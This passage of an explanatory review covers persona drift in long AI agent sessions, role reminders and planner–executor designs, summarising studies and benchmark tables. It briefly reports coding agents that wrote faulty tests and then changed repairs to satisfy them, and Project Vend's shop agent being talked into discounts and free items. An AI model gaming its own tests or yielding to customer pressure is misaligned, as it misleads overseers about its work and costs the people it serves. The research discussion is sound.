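| Comparison | Conversations on other subjects | Filler text of the same length |
| Coding result | Slight drift in three models | Gap of at least 0.30 in 17 of 23 models |

The type of question seems to matter more than the length of the session. Length is probably not the main cause, because several models in the real sessions drifted within 25 steps. Lu and colleagues found that coding requests keep a model near its default, while questions about its inner life move it away. An agent might therefore behave normally throughout a repair and sound different only when someone asks what it likes. But the filler condition used the same personal questions, so they can't explain the gap between the filler and real sessions by themselves, and the drift requires both a real session and a personal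 question.

The measures can also give conflicting results for the same model. Qwen3-32B had an average gap of 0.469 across the 57 sessions. When Ding and colleagues pushed its activations back towards the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis, the projection recovered but the judge's score fell slightly. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, showed little drift in coding on either measure.

The real sessions also complicate the idea that models drift back to their default role. The fictional characters faded into the ordinary assistant, but the coding models moved away from it. Both results would make sense if recent text often outweighs the system prompt or training that set the role.

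### When and how to remind a model

If recent text has the most influence, a developer can reintroduce the role as the session goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who told a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns. After every four turns, four judge models rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3, so the maximum total was 54.

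Some conversations had reminders after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, the program sent a reminder only when the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its starting level. A reminder repeated the whole role description, told the model in two sentences to remember its role, or gave a specific correction. To write the correction, another model compared the current ratings with the initial ones and addressed the symptoms that had changed.

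| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Whole role | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole role | When drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction | When drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

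Waiting for drift to appear gave no consistent advantage over the fixed schedule. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, since most of these conversations needed at least three. The specific correction did far better, but the 87% covers only the decline after turn 8, when reminders could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the score still fell by almost eight points. The correction also targeted the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated, an advantage that a developer without such a precise scale wouldn't have.

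Leins and colleagues deleted each reminder after the model's next reply. This may be one reason their reminders wore off quickly, while the reminder in the coding sessions, which stayed in the context, kept working. The coding reminder was also easier for the model to follow, because it called for the manner that the model's training already favours.

The result suggests telling the agent specifically what it did wrong instead of repeating its role. "You changed the date code without running the test" would probably work better than "Remember that you are a careful planner". A person or a monitoring model has to notice the lapse first, though, and a monitoring model requires extra computation.

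### From personas to planners

These studies measured identity, tone and traits, which provide only indirect evidence about whether a planner turns into an executor. An agent could start expressing a love of Python and still plan as carefully as before, or it could keep its polite, cautious tone but stop weighing alternatives and just run the next command.

The assistant axis would probably not show that second change. Lu and colleagues found roles such as analyst, reviewer and debugger near the assistant end, so a planner and an executor would presumably both lie there, and a model could move from planning to executing with hardly any change in its position on the axis. The role of planner might also last longer than that of vampire, because it is closer to the model's default.

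Ding and colleagues came closer to measuring execution. After the real session, Claude models more often broke an instruction to output a single command without an introduction. But when three models made the next tool call in the session, their calls matched the recorded one better after the session's own text than after text from an unrelated session. The improvement came mainly from useful information about the task, and it was significant in only one model when missing or unreadable calls counted as failures. A model's manner can therefore change without its tool calls getting worse.

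A direct test would give an agent the planner's system prompt and let it read files and run tests for 200 steps. Researchers would then copy the context and ask the agent whether to rewrite the stored reservations. They would ask a fresh copy of the model the same question, with the same prompt and a short summary of the same facts. If the agent from the long session considered fewer alternatives or chose to act sooner, the session would have weakened its planning. Repeating the planner's instructions just before the question would help show whether the role had faded or the longer context had made planning harder.

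## Passing a plan from a planner to an executor

Reminders are meant to keep a model in its role as its context grows. A developer can instead give the planning to a separate model call with its own context, which keeps test output and error messages away from the planner's instructions. The planner then sends its plan to another agent, the executor. Whether this helps depends on what the plan contains, what the executor does with it, and when the results go back to the planner.

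### One repair in two contexts

For the booking fault, the planner would receive the fault report, the engineer's rule about stored reservations and perhaps a list of files. It might write this plan:

1. Write a test that books a trip at 11 p.m. and reproduces the wrong date.
2. Find the code that converts the date.
3. Correct the conversion.
4. Run the test again.

The executor turns each step of the plan into exact commands. In Plan-and-Act, a web-browsing system by Erdogan and colleagues, the executor reads the plan and the current web page's code, then outputs one action, such as clicking a particular link. The planner only has to write "Navigate to the Contributors section", and the executor finds the link.

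The planner's and executor's contexts usually overlap. In *Planner Matters!* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), both agents received the task and the current screenshot. The planner also received notes from earlier successful runs, and the executor received the plan and a list of possible actions. CODA's planner and executor shared even more, including the history. Narrowing the executor's context makes it cleaner, but the executor then can't make up for anything the planner leaves out.

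Most planners write plain numbered lists. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) adds a few keywords that a program can enforce. IF makes a step conditional, GOTO jumps to another step, and FORALL repeats a step for every item in a list. FORALL was introduced because models told to do something for a whole set usually did it for only part of it. If the engineer wanted the agent to check every reservation made after 10 p.m., a FORALL step would make the program go through them one by one.

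Systems also differ in when control returns to the planner. Suppose step 2 shows that the conversion is correct and the database holds the wrong dates. With a fixed plan, the executor moves on to step 3 and has to change code that already works. With replanning, the planner receives the finding and rewrites the remaining steps so that the executor prepares the repair on a copy of the database, then asks the engineer before changing any reservation.

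Erdogan and colleagues' planner writes each new plan using the current page, the earlier plans and the actions so far, so the plan can also store what the executor has found. In one task, a user wanted to follow the top contributor to a software project. The first plan could only include a step to find out who that was. Once the executor had opened the list of contributors, the planner could put the answer into the next plan.

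Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that replanning after every action is slow, and suggest that the executor could decide when it needs a new plan. But that gives some of the deliberation back to the executor, and an executor that overlooks the surprise in step 2 won't request a new plan.

### A fast agent and a slow agent

Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić (2024) proposed an early division of this kind at Google DeepMind in *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow*. They based it on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Their sleep-coaching system had a Talker, which replied to the user, and a Reasoner, which planned, called tools and kept a record of the user's goals and problems. Both used Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because the Reasoner both planned and called tools, the division doesn't quite match the one between planner and executor.

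The two agents communicated through a shared memory. The Talker normally used the latest record in memory without waiting for the Reasoner to update it. This kept the conversation quick, but the Talker could rely on outdated information. In one conversation, a user asked for a plan to deal with noise and light in the bedroom. The record did not yet show that the conversation had reached the planning phase, so the Talker improvised a generic plan. The user then had to ask for a more step-by-step plan with resources.

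Christakopoulou and colleagues called such replies snap judgements. To prevent them, they made the Talker wait for the Reasoner whenever the record showed the planning phase. This rule fails when the record is out of date, as it was in that conversation. They presented example conversations rather than measurements, so their work shows how two agents can run at different speeds but not whether two do better than one.

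### What raised the scores in Plan-and-Act

Erdogan and colleagues tested their argument about overload by training two copies of Llama 3.3 70B separately, one to plan and one to act. The planner and executor therefore had separate weights as well as separate contexts.

Off-the-shelf models write poor plans for unfamiliar websites, so Erdogan and colleagues had to produce training data. They started with 1,113 examples from WebArena-Lite and added 923 runs in which a web agent attempted new tasks and another model judged the result successful. A teacher model then inferred a plan from each run and matched the plan's steps to actions in the run. Each run supplied about eight examples for the executor but only one for the planner, so GPT-4o wrote 10,000 more pairs of requests and plans, followed by 5,000 aimed at the kinds of task the system had failed.

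The table shows the percentage of the 165 WebArena-Lite tasks that each combination solved:

| Planner | Untrained executor | Executor trained on the 1,113 examples | Executor also trained on the 923 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.85 | 36.36 | 36.97 |
| Untrained | 14.21 | 17.16 | 23.63 |
| Trained, with a fixed plan | 29.63 | 42.42 | 43.63 |
| Trained, with a new plan after every action | 44.24 | 48.48 | 53.94 |
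| The same, with both agents reasoning before they answer | – | – | 57.58 |

With an untrained executor, adding an untrained planner raised success by 4.4 percentage points, or about seven tasks. Training the planner added another 15.4 points, and replanning added 14.6. Separating the planner from the executor therefore accounts for only about an eighth of the total gain with an untrained executor.

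With the best-trained executor, adding an untrained planner lowered the success rate from 36.97% to 23.63%. Erdogan and colleagues think the unsuitable plans confused the executor. Training the planner on only the 1,113 original examples lowered the rate further, to 20.60%, because the planner overfitted to them. Fixed plans beat having no planner only after the planner had trained on the 10,000 extra plans, and their lead eventually reached 6.7 points. Replanning then added 10.3 points, and reasoning before each answer added another 3.6.

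Even these figures don't fully separate the causes. The replanning planner had also trained on examples of revised plans, so some of the gain from replanning came from training. The agent without a planner never trained on the 15,000 synthetic plans, though it could have learned from them to write a plan into its own context before acting. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that good, up-to-date plans help, but not whether a separate planner needs to write them.

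### Dividing the agent or training it

Wu and colleagues also trained a single agent, a comparison that *Plan-and-Act* lacks. Before any training, they split each of three off-the-shelf models into a planner and an executor, with the planner updating its plan at every step. On tasks from four websites, success rose from 12.3% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 20.4% to 44.2% for GPT-4o and from 36.0% to 40.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The strongest model gained far less than the other two, so current models, which are stronger still, may gain less from the same split.

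Next, they used reinforcement learning on 320 web tasks. In the divided system, they trained only the planner. For comparison, they trained a single agent with the same data and settings. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved across nine groups of web tasks:

| Model | Single agent, untrained | Single agent, trained | Divided, untrained | Divided, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 7.9 | 21.1 | 12.4 | 24.0 |
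| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.5 | 26.1 | 27.4 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.9 | 30.3 | 35.2 | 35.8 |

For the smallest model, training a single agent helped far more than splitting an untrained one into a planner and an executor. For the 8-billion-parameter model, splitting helped more than training a single agent, and training the planner afterwards added almost nothing. Among the trained systems, the split agent scored 2.9, 9.0 and 5.5 points higher than the single agent.

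The divided system in this table made three model calls per step and had a third agent that supplied notes from earlier successful runs. Its leads therefore combine the effects of division, memory and computation, although Wu and colleagues argue that the gains are larger than extra computation alone would give a single model.

Wu and colleagues also trained the planner and executor together, with one set of weights for both. Average success on the four websites was 40.9%, compared with 48.5% when they trained only the planner. They attribute the difference to "role confusion" between long-range planning and precise action. This would be interference in the shared weights, but the results varied widely by site: joint training did much worse than planner-only training on Amazon and Allrecipes, equally well on Google Maps and better on Coursera. Training only the executor gave an average of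 40.1%, so joint training may have done worse just because less of the training went to the planner, which most needed improving.

The planner also seems to be the best place to use a larger model. When Wu and colleagues enlarged one agent at a time, success rose fastest with the planner's size. They fitted lines relating success to the logarithm of model size, with slopes of 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the executor and 15.6 for all agents enlarged together. Enlarging every agent should help at least as much as enlarging the planner alone, so the fit is too rough for precise comparisons.

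### A plan in the prompt is only advice

A good plan has little effect if the executor doesn't use it. In many systems, the plan is only text in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct loop, and the program doesn't check whether the executor's actions are part of the plan.

Liu and colleagues found that such advice still helps. All four of their coding models fixed fewer bugs without the standard four-phase plan in the prompt, including the DeepSeek models, which often skipped phases when they had the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised every model's success rate, which fits the earlier evidence that recent text has more influence than the system prompt.

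Departing from a plan is not always a mistake. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction phase for easy bugs and followed the plan more closely for hard ones. Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan, and for 4 to 16 bugs per model this held across repeated runs. When given the plan, the models had written faulty tests to reproduce these bugs, then kept changing the repair to satisfy those tests. Liu and colleagues caution that the models may have seen some of the correct repairs in training.

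A plan can also make a model perform worse when nothing enforces the steps. Srivastava and colleagues tested GPT-4o solving problems directly, solving them with instructions to carry out a plan, and working through the same kind of plan in RunAgent.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with a plan | RunAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 58.3% | 46.9% | 81.1% |
| Planning trips | 3.1% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
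| Statistics problems | 72.2% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Calculus problems | 70.7% | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| Differential equations | 50% | 42% | 62% |

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the plan shifted GPT-4o's attention from solving the problem to following instructions, without making it take the steps one at a time. RunAgent enforces step-by-step execution. For each step, it chooses a direct answer, a tool or Python code, then checks the result against the task's constraints and retries if the check fails.

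If an unenforced plan interferes with problem-solving, we would expect this pattern. But RunAgent's lead could also have other causes, because GPT-4o alone had neither the retries nor the code. Turning off the constraint checks lowered RunAgent's scheduling score only to 75.4%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system.

### Declared plans and executed plans

Oota and colleagues tested enforcement more directly, with three models on four benchmarks. They kept the model and its tools the same across three conditions. In the first, the model acted in a ReAct loop without a plan. In the second, it wrote a plan first, which went into the prompt of the same loop. In the third, it chose one of four kinds of plan, and a program passed the task to an executor built for that kind.

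The four executors would handle the booking fault differently. A fixed-plan executor follows the original steps without revising them. A sequential executor takes one step, then revises the rest if necessary. A hierarchical executor divides the repair into subgoals, such as finding the cause and testing the correction, and gives them to separate workers. A search executor writes up to four alternative plans, perhaps one that repairs the date conversion and another that repairs the storage. It runs each from a fresh start, and a model judges which run went best. Trying several plans works on a copy of the booking software but would be dangerous on live reservations.

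For the ReAct loop with a plan, a program checked whether the agent's actions matched all the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages among the three models:

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
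| Mind2Web (websites) | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repairs) | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena (websites) | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

Outside WebArena, the agents departed from most of their plans. They kept to long plans much less often than to short ones, but this could happen even if they didn't lose track of the plan as they worked, because a long plan has more steps that can go wrong. If an agent had a constant 80% chance of carrying out each step in order, it would complete 51% of three-step plans, 33% of five-step plans and 11% of ten-step plans. These figures are fairly close to those for Mind2Web.

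The measure is also rough. Two people independently judged whether the agent had kept to its plan in 100 ALFWorld runs, and they agreed on only 71. The program agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other.

Some departures from the plan are sensible, too. One plan for heating a tomato had two paths, depending on whether the tomato was in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent opened the fridge, then took the tomato from the countertop, so it had no reason to complete both paths.

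### Enforcement, extra attempts and cost

The next table shows the percentage of tasks DeepSeek-V4 solved in each condition. To get the results for the four executors, Oota and colleagues overrode the model's choice and ran every task with each one.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in a ReAct loop | Fixed plan | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
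| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |

Adding a plan to the ReAct loop changed little, and on two benchmarks it lowered the score. The headline gains, from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, are the differences between the ReAct loop with a plan and the best executor on each benchmark. When the baseline is the agent without a plan, the SWE-bench gain shrinks from 8.2 points to 5.8. On Mind2Web, no executor beat the agent without a plan. Choosing the best of four executors after seeing the results also inflates the gains slightly.

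Oota and colleagues conclude that a plan needs an executor that preserves its structure, but their results support a weaker claim. If enforcing the plan alone produced the gains, the fixed-plan executor should benefit most, because it follows the original steps most strictly. It scored 7.6 points higher than the ReAct loop with a plan on ALFWorld and 1.2 points higher on SWE-bench, but 10 points lower on WebArena. The large gains came from executors that also divided the task into subgoals or tried several plans.

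On SWE-bench, the best executor, a hierarchical one, rarely finished its plans. In one set of runs, it planned an average of 13.7 steps per bug and completed 2.0 of them before its budget ran out. It completed the entire plan for only 0.5% of the bugs, so carrying out the plan faithfully can't explain why it solved 44.2% of them. Dividing the problem into subgoals may have helped the workers find the fault sooner, or the extra model calls may have helped.

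The search executor has an advantage because it averaged 3.35 candidate plans per task across all the experiments. To test how much this mattered, Oota and colleagues ran the ReAct loop without a plan three times and had the same kind of judge choose the best run. This solved 52.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with the search executor's 91.8%, and 45.2% of WebArena tasks, compared with 58.0%. On SWE-bench, it solved 41.0%, slightly more than the search executor's 40.0%. Multiple plans therefore help more than extra attempts alone in household and web tasks, where they can make the agent look in different places, but apparently not in bug repair.

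The main weakness in bug repair may be choosing between attempts. At least one of the three plain attempts succeeded for 51.3% of the bugs, more than any of the four executors fixed. A developer with reliable tests might gain more by running a simple agent three times than by building a planner and an executor.

The hierarchical and search executors also generally used more tokens and model calls than the other arrangements. The extra computation doesn't fully explain the differences in success, since on ALFWorld the search executor solved more tasks than the hierarchical one with fewer tokens. But a planner-executor system's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many tokens, calls and attempts it used.

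Letting the model choose the kind of plan for each task worked less well than using the best executor for every task. DeepSeek-V4's choices led to success on 72.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 41.5% of SWE-bench bugs. Randomly reassigning the same choices among the tasks would have given 74.5% and 40.6%. The model's choices were not reliably better than the reshuffled ones in any of the ten combinations of model and benchmark tested this way. Letting DeepSeek-V4 think before choosing lowered its ALFWorld result to 65.6%. Adding examples of which kind of plan had worked on other tasks raised that to 81.2%, well short of 91.8%.

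Choosing executors better might not help much. Picking an executor that succeeded on each ALFWorld task, in hindsight, would have solved 95.3% of the tasks, but running the search executor three times per task solved 97.8%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. For the booking software, the engineer would probably do better to test the executors on past faults and use the best one for every repair than to let the agent choose each time.

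## The same model in one context or several

In many planner-executor systems, both agents run the same model, so only their instructions, their tools and the text they see can differ. If the model performs as well when it takes both roles in turn in a single conversation, the engineer has no reason to run two agents.

### When separate agents make no difference

*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) works out when the two arrangements are equivalent. It treats a workflow as a network of agents, each with a base model b, a role prompt p and a set of tools. Rules in ordinary code decide which agent goes next. At step t, the rules choose agent i. The model receives that agent's role prompt, p_i, and the history so far, h_(t−1), and draws its next message from the distribution

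b(· | p_i, h_(t−1)).

The message and any tool result join the history, and the next step begins.

Now suppose that one model works through the same steps in a single conversation and takes on each role prompt in turn. The paper's proposition is that both systems produce the same distribution of complete transcripts under three conditions:

- A tool always has the same effect when it receives the same inputs.
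- The choice of the next role depends only on the visible history and the tool results.
- The model always picks the most likely token, or both systems use the same random numbers.

The proof goes through the transcript one step at a time. Both systems start with the same task. At each step, the rules choose the same role for the same history, so the model receives the same text in both systems and its next message has the same distribution. The histories therefore still match in distribution after that step, and the same argument applies to the next one. For example, if the planner proposes repairing the date conversion in 70% of runs, and the executor carries out that proposal correctly 90% of the time, each system will propose and correctly make the repair in 63% of runs.

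The condition about random numbers is stricter than necessary. If the two systems draw independently from the same distribution, individual runs may differ, but the results will still match over many runs. The essential assumption is that a language model carries only text from one call to the next. Many systems also keep a key-value cache of calculations for text the model has already processed, but this only saves the model from repeating them.

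If two roles see the same text and receive the same role prompts, calling them separate agents changes nothing. Any advantage from separating them must come from hiding some of the text from a role, using more computation or running a different model.

The proposition covers an agent that takes the roles in turn, but not one whose prompt combines both sets of instructions at every step. The combined-prompt agent draws from b(· | p_1, p_2, h), which is a different distribution, so it could plan and act much worse than a divided system without contradicting the proof.

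### One conversation against separate calls

The same paper tested the idea with workflows from two search algorithms. AFlow makes small changes to a workflow and tends to build on the versions that score well. OneFlow, the paper's own algorithm, adds a second model that reviews each change and looks for cheaper ways to achieve the same thing. GPT-4o mini then ran each finished workflow both as separate calls and as one growing conversation. The table gives average scores over three runs on tests of coding (HumanEval and MBPP), maths (GSM8K and MATH) and question answering (HotpotQA and DROP):

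| Test | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

On average, using one conversation lowered AFlow's score by 1.2 points and raised OneFlow's by 0.4. AFlow's 3.7-point drop on HotpotQA is unlikely to be due to chance, because repeated runs differed by only a few tenths of a point. OneFlow's HotpotQA workflow had the same score, cost and token counts in both setups, probably because it made only one call and there was nothing to combine.

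The proposition didn't apply exactly because the two versions received different text, so each pair of columns could differ by more than noise. The separate calls received only what the workflow's code passed to them, while the single conversation kept everything, including the earlier role prompts. With the small model Qwen-3 8B, AFlow's single conversation used 3,269 input tokens per HumanEval problem, compared with 2,302 for the separate calls. It also solved 90.5% of the problems, compared with 86.8%, a difference of about five problems out of 131.

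The additional text therefore seems to have helped Qwen write code and hurt GPT-4o mini on HotpotQA. Some workflows generate several answers and compare them. In one conversation, the model can see its earlier answers when it writes later ones, so the answers are no longer independent. This may have caused the loss on HotpotQA, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

On the trip-planning tasks of *TravelPlanner*, which are closer to the engineer's mixture of planning and tool use, one conversation matched the success rate of the separate agents and cost less. One conversation was also cheaper for AFlow on five of the six tests in the table, although the GPT-4o mini costs are estimates that assume ideal reuse of the cache. The researchers measured running times with Qwen, and the two versions took about equally long.

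Workflows that mixed GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku beat the best same-model result on only two of the six tests, by at most 0.4 points, and did 5.1 points worse on HumanEval. A person who knew the strengths of each model might have combined them better than the search algorithm did.

No condition in these experiments put all of a workflow's role prompts into one prompt. OneFlow's reviewing model had instructions never to ask for reasoning and strict formatting in the same prompt, on the grounds that a model can't do both at once. Mittal's formatting experiment gives that rule some support, but in OneFlow it was an assumption built into the search. The results show that one model can often take roles in turn without much loss, but not whether it can take them all at once.

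### All the roles in one session

*EnRealWorld* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a combined prompt. Its system receives a video of a physical task, such as attaching a table leg, and builds a simulation in which the objects behave realistically. GPT-6.1 Sol fills all three roles in the system. A manager turns the input into checkable requirements, an engineer builds the simulation, and a researcher plans tests from the original input without seeing the engineer's unfinished work.

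For comparison, they put all three role prompts into one session and let the agent decide the order of work. They also tested the system's special tools with and without the role prompts. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 39 tasks. Function measures whether the simulation completes the task in the video. The overall score is the average of the other three scores.

| Arrangement | Overall | Function | Geometry | Dynamics |
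|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session, plain agent | 46.0 | 26.8 | 64.5 | 46.7 |
| One session, role prompts | 51.5 | 39.7 | 67.6 | 47.0 |
| One session, special tools | 46.8 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 45.6 |
| One session, role prompts and tools | 50.7 | 38.8 | 65.8 | 47.4 |
| Separate contexts, role prompts and tools | 53.6 | 53.2 | 60.1 | 47.3 |

Putting the role prompts into one session produced 5.5 points of the full system's 7.6-point gain. If holding several roles at once seriously harmed performance, giving them all to one agent should have helped much less.

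Guo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that mixing role instructions and tool outputs in one context causes interference. Part of their evidence is that adding the tools to the role prompts lowered the overall score, but only by 0.8 points. The rest is the gain from using separate contexts, which raised the function score by 14.4 points but lowered the geometry score by 5.7. We wouldn't expect that drop if a shared context simply made the agent worse at everything.

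The full system also had rounds of discussion, a fixed order of stages and repeated tests after each repair, and the comparison did not match its computation to that of the single sessions. The independent tests could explain much of the gain in function. An engineer that misreads the video may write tests that repeat the mistake, while a researcher that hasn't seen the engineer's work can catch it. That would be a benefit of hiding the engineer's work from the researcher, but it would not show that planning and building interfere.

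### Hiding a misleading history

Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Logic from Persona*, separated the effect of hidden text from that of a dedicated prompt. They had two small models give advice in the voice of a fictional character. In one task, a tired user plans to drink three energy drinks before a pitch to investors, and the correct advice is to avoid caffeine, nap for 20 minutes and use cold water. The other is a legal question about digital tokens.

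In the combined arrangement, one prompt asked for both an assessment of the problem and a reply in character. In the divided arrangement, one call wrote the assessment and another put it into the character's voice. Nakatsu and Wang ran the assessment call both with and without the conversation history, in which the assistant had already tolerated an energy drink. A program scored each assessment from 0.15 to 1 by looking for the required advice. Each figure is an average of 20 runs:

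| History | Llama 8B: combined | Llama 8B: divided, history visible | Llama 8B: divided, history hidden | Gemma 4B: combined | Gemma 4B: divided, history visible | Gemma 4B: divided, history hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Misleading chat | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| Chat and a long message | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
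| Chat, long message and more character examples | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

Without a history, dividing the roles gave Llama no advantage. When the program hid the history, both models' scores stayed constant because the assessment call received an identical prompt every time.

The most informative comparison is between the combined prompt and the divided call that included the history. Llama read the same misleading text with the same adapter in both, but gave much better assessments when it didn't also have to speak in character. A larger budget can't explain the improvement, since the scores cover only the assessment call. The result is close to the definition of interference, although speaking in character is a different task from carrying out a plan.

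Most of the loss came from replies in the wrong format. With the two longest histories, Llama's replies to the combined prompt lacked the required structure in 80% and 95% of runs. When Nakatsu and Wang scored the whole text regardless of structure, the combined prompt scored 0.33 and 0.38, compared with 0.68 and 0.66 for the divided call. Only the gap between 0.33 and 0.68 was statistically significant. Gemma failed with the misleading history whether or not it had a dedicated prompt, so only hiding the text protected it.

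Hiding text can also remove useful information. The misleading chat contained some correct advice, which is probably why Llama's divided call scored 0.80 with the chat and 0.66 without it. Both models are tiny by current standards, and two tasks are too few to show how large these effects usually are.

Hiding unhelpful text should help more when there is more of it. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) found such a pattern in agents that operate phones. Removing the division between planning, deciding and executing lowered success by 26.1 percentage points on one set of tasks, but the division brought no significant gain on short tasks that fit on a single screen. The paper attributes the benefit to the divided agents' focused contexts. Short tasks leave less text to hide, but they also need less planning, which could explain the pattern instead.

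### GPT-4o among irrelevant tools

*Decoupling Reasoning from Action* (Sompalle, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, compared three arrangements of GPT-4o on tasks from MCPBench. In the undivided arrangement, one agent planned, called tools and kept the record of its work. In the partial split, a planner and an executor shared a memory. In the full split, the planner, the executor and the memory were separate, and the agents consulted the memory only when they needed it.

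The quality measures match those of *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark whose tasks are ordinary requests that don't name any tools. In one, the user asks for a week-long hiking trip from Denver, with driving times, campsites, weather and park alerts. The agent has to choose from a large collection of tools, many of them irrelevant, and another model judges its work.

Sompalle varied the number of irrelevant distractors from 6 to 25 in six steps, and ran 15 tasks for each combination of arrangement and distractor level. All three arrangements finished every task. The scores below are out of ten:

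| Measure | What it covers | Undivided | Full split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter accuracy | Whether tool calls have correct and complete inputs | 8.08 | 7.12 |
| Tool appropriateness | Whether each tool suits its subtask | 7.80 | 6.94 |
| Grounding | Whether evidence supports the answer | 7.49 | 7.37 |
| Dependency awareness | Whether the plan respects the links between tools | 5.95 | 5.67 |
| Planning effectiveness | Whether the work is coherent and efficient | 4.77 | 4.63 |

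The undivided agent scored higher on every measure, but three of the gaps are smaller than 0.3 points and may be noise. Two of the measures overlap, because *MCP-Bench* counts dependency awareness as part of planning effectiveness. The two large gaps are both in execution, where the undivided agent should have scored lower if planning in the same context had made GPT-4o worse at using its tools.

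Sompalle suggests that GPT-4o used the raw record of its actions as an aid to reasoning, and that the full split removed this aid. The partial split could test this, since its planner and executor shared a memory. It came first on none of the five measures, and Sompalle calls it the worst of both worlds. But that result doesn't rule out second place on all five, so it doesn't show that sharing a memory failed to help.

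The case for division in this study rests on how the running time grew:

| Arrangement | Time with 6 distractors | Time with 25 distractors | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 71 s | 231 s | 3.24 times |
| Partial split | 108 s | 244 s | 2.26 times |
| Full split | 189 s | 260 s | 1.38 times |

The full split slowed down least, partly because it was so slow to begin with. With 25 distractors, the undivided agent was still the fastest of the three. If both times kept rising at their own average rates, the full split would catch up with the undivided agent at about 31 distractors. Sompalle concludes that separate roles work better when there are many distractors, but the evidence for this concerns speed. *Decoupling Reasoning from Action* presents its quality comparison as applying to low levels of distraction, and it doesn't show that the full split produces better work at high levels.

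The study is small, and its model, GPT-4o, is old. When Wang and colleagues tested 20 models in 2025, GPT-4o scored 0.595 overall, while GPT-5 scored 0.749 and was much better at planning. Newer models may lose less time to irrelevant tools, which would reduce the only advantage of dividing the work in this study.

### A shopkeeper and a manager with the same weights

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tried dividing roles in a real business. Claudius, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude models, sold snacks and other goods to the company's staff from a small shop in the office. In the first phase, Claudius ran the whole shop alone. Anthropic gave it note-taking tools because the full history would not have fit in its context window. Claudius lost money, partly because customers persuaded it to give discounts and free items.

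For the second phase, Anthropic added a manager named Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. The manager set sales targets, and Claudius, the shopkeeper, had to report to it and ask it to approve financial decisions. This roughly separated deliberating from acting, since the manager decided when to hold back and Claudius dealt with customers.

Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half after the manager arrived. But the manager approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite the manager.

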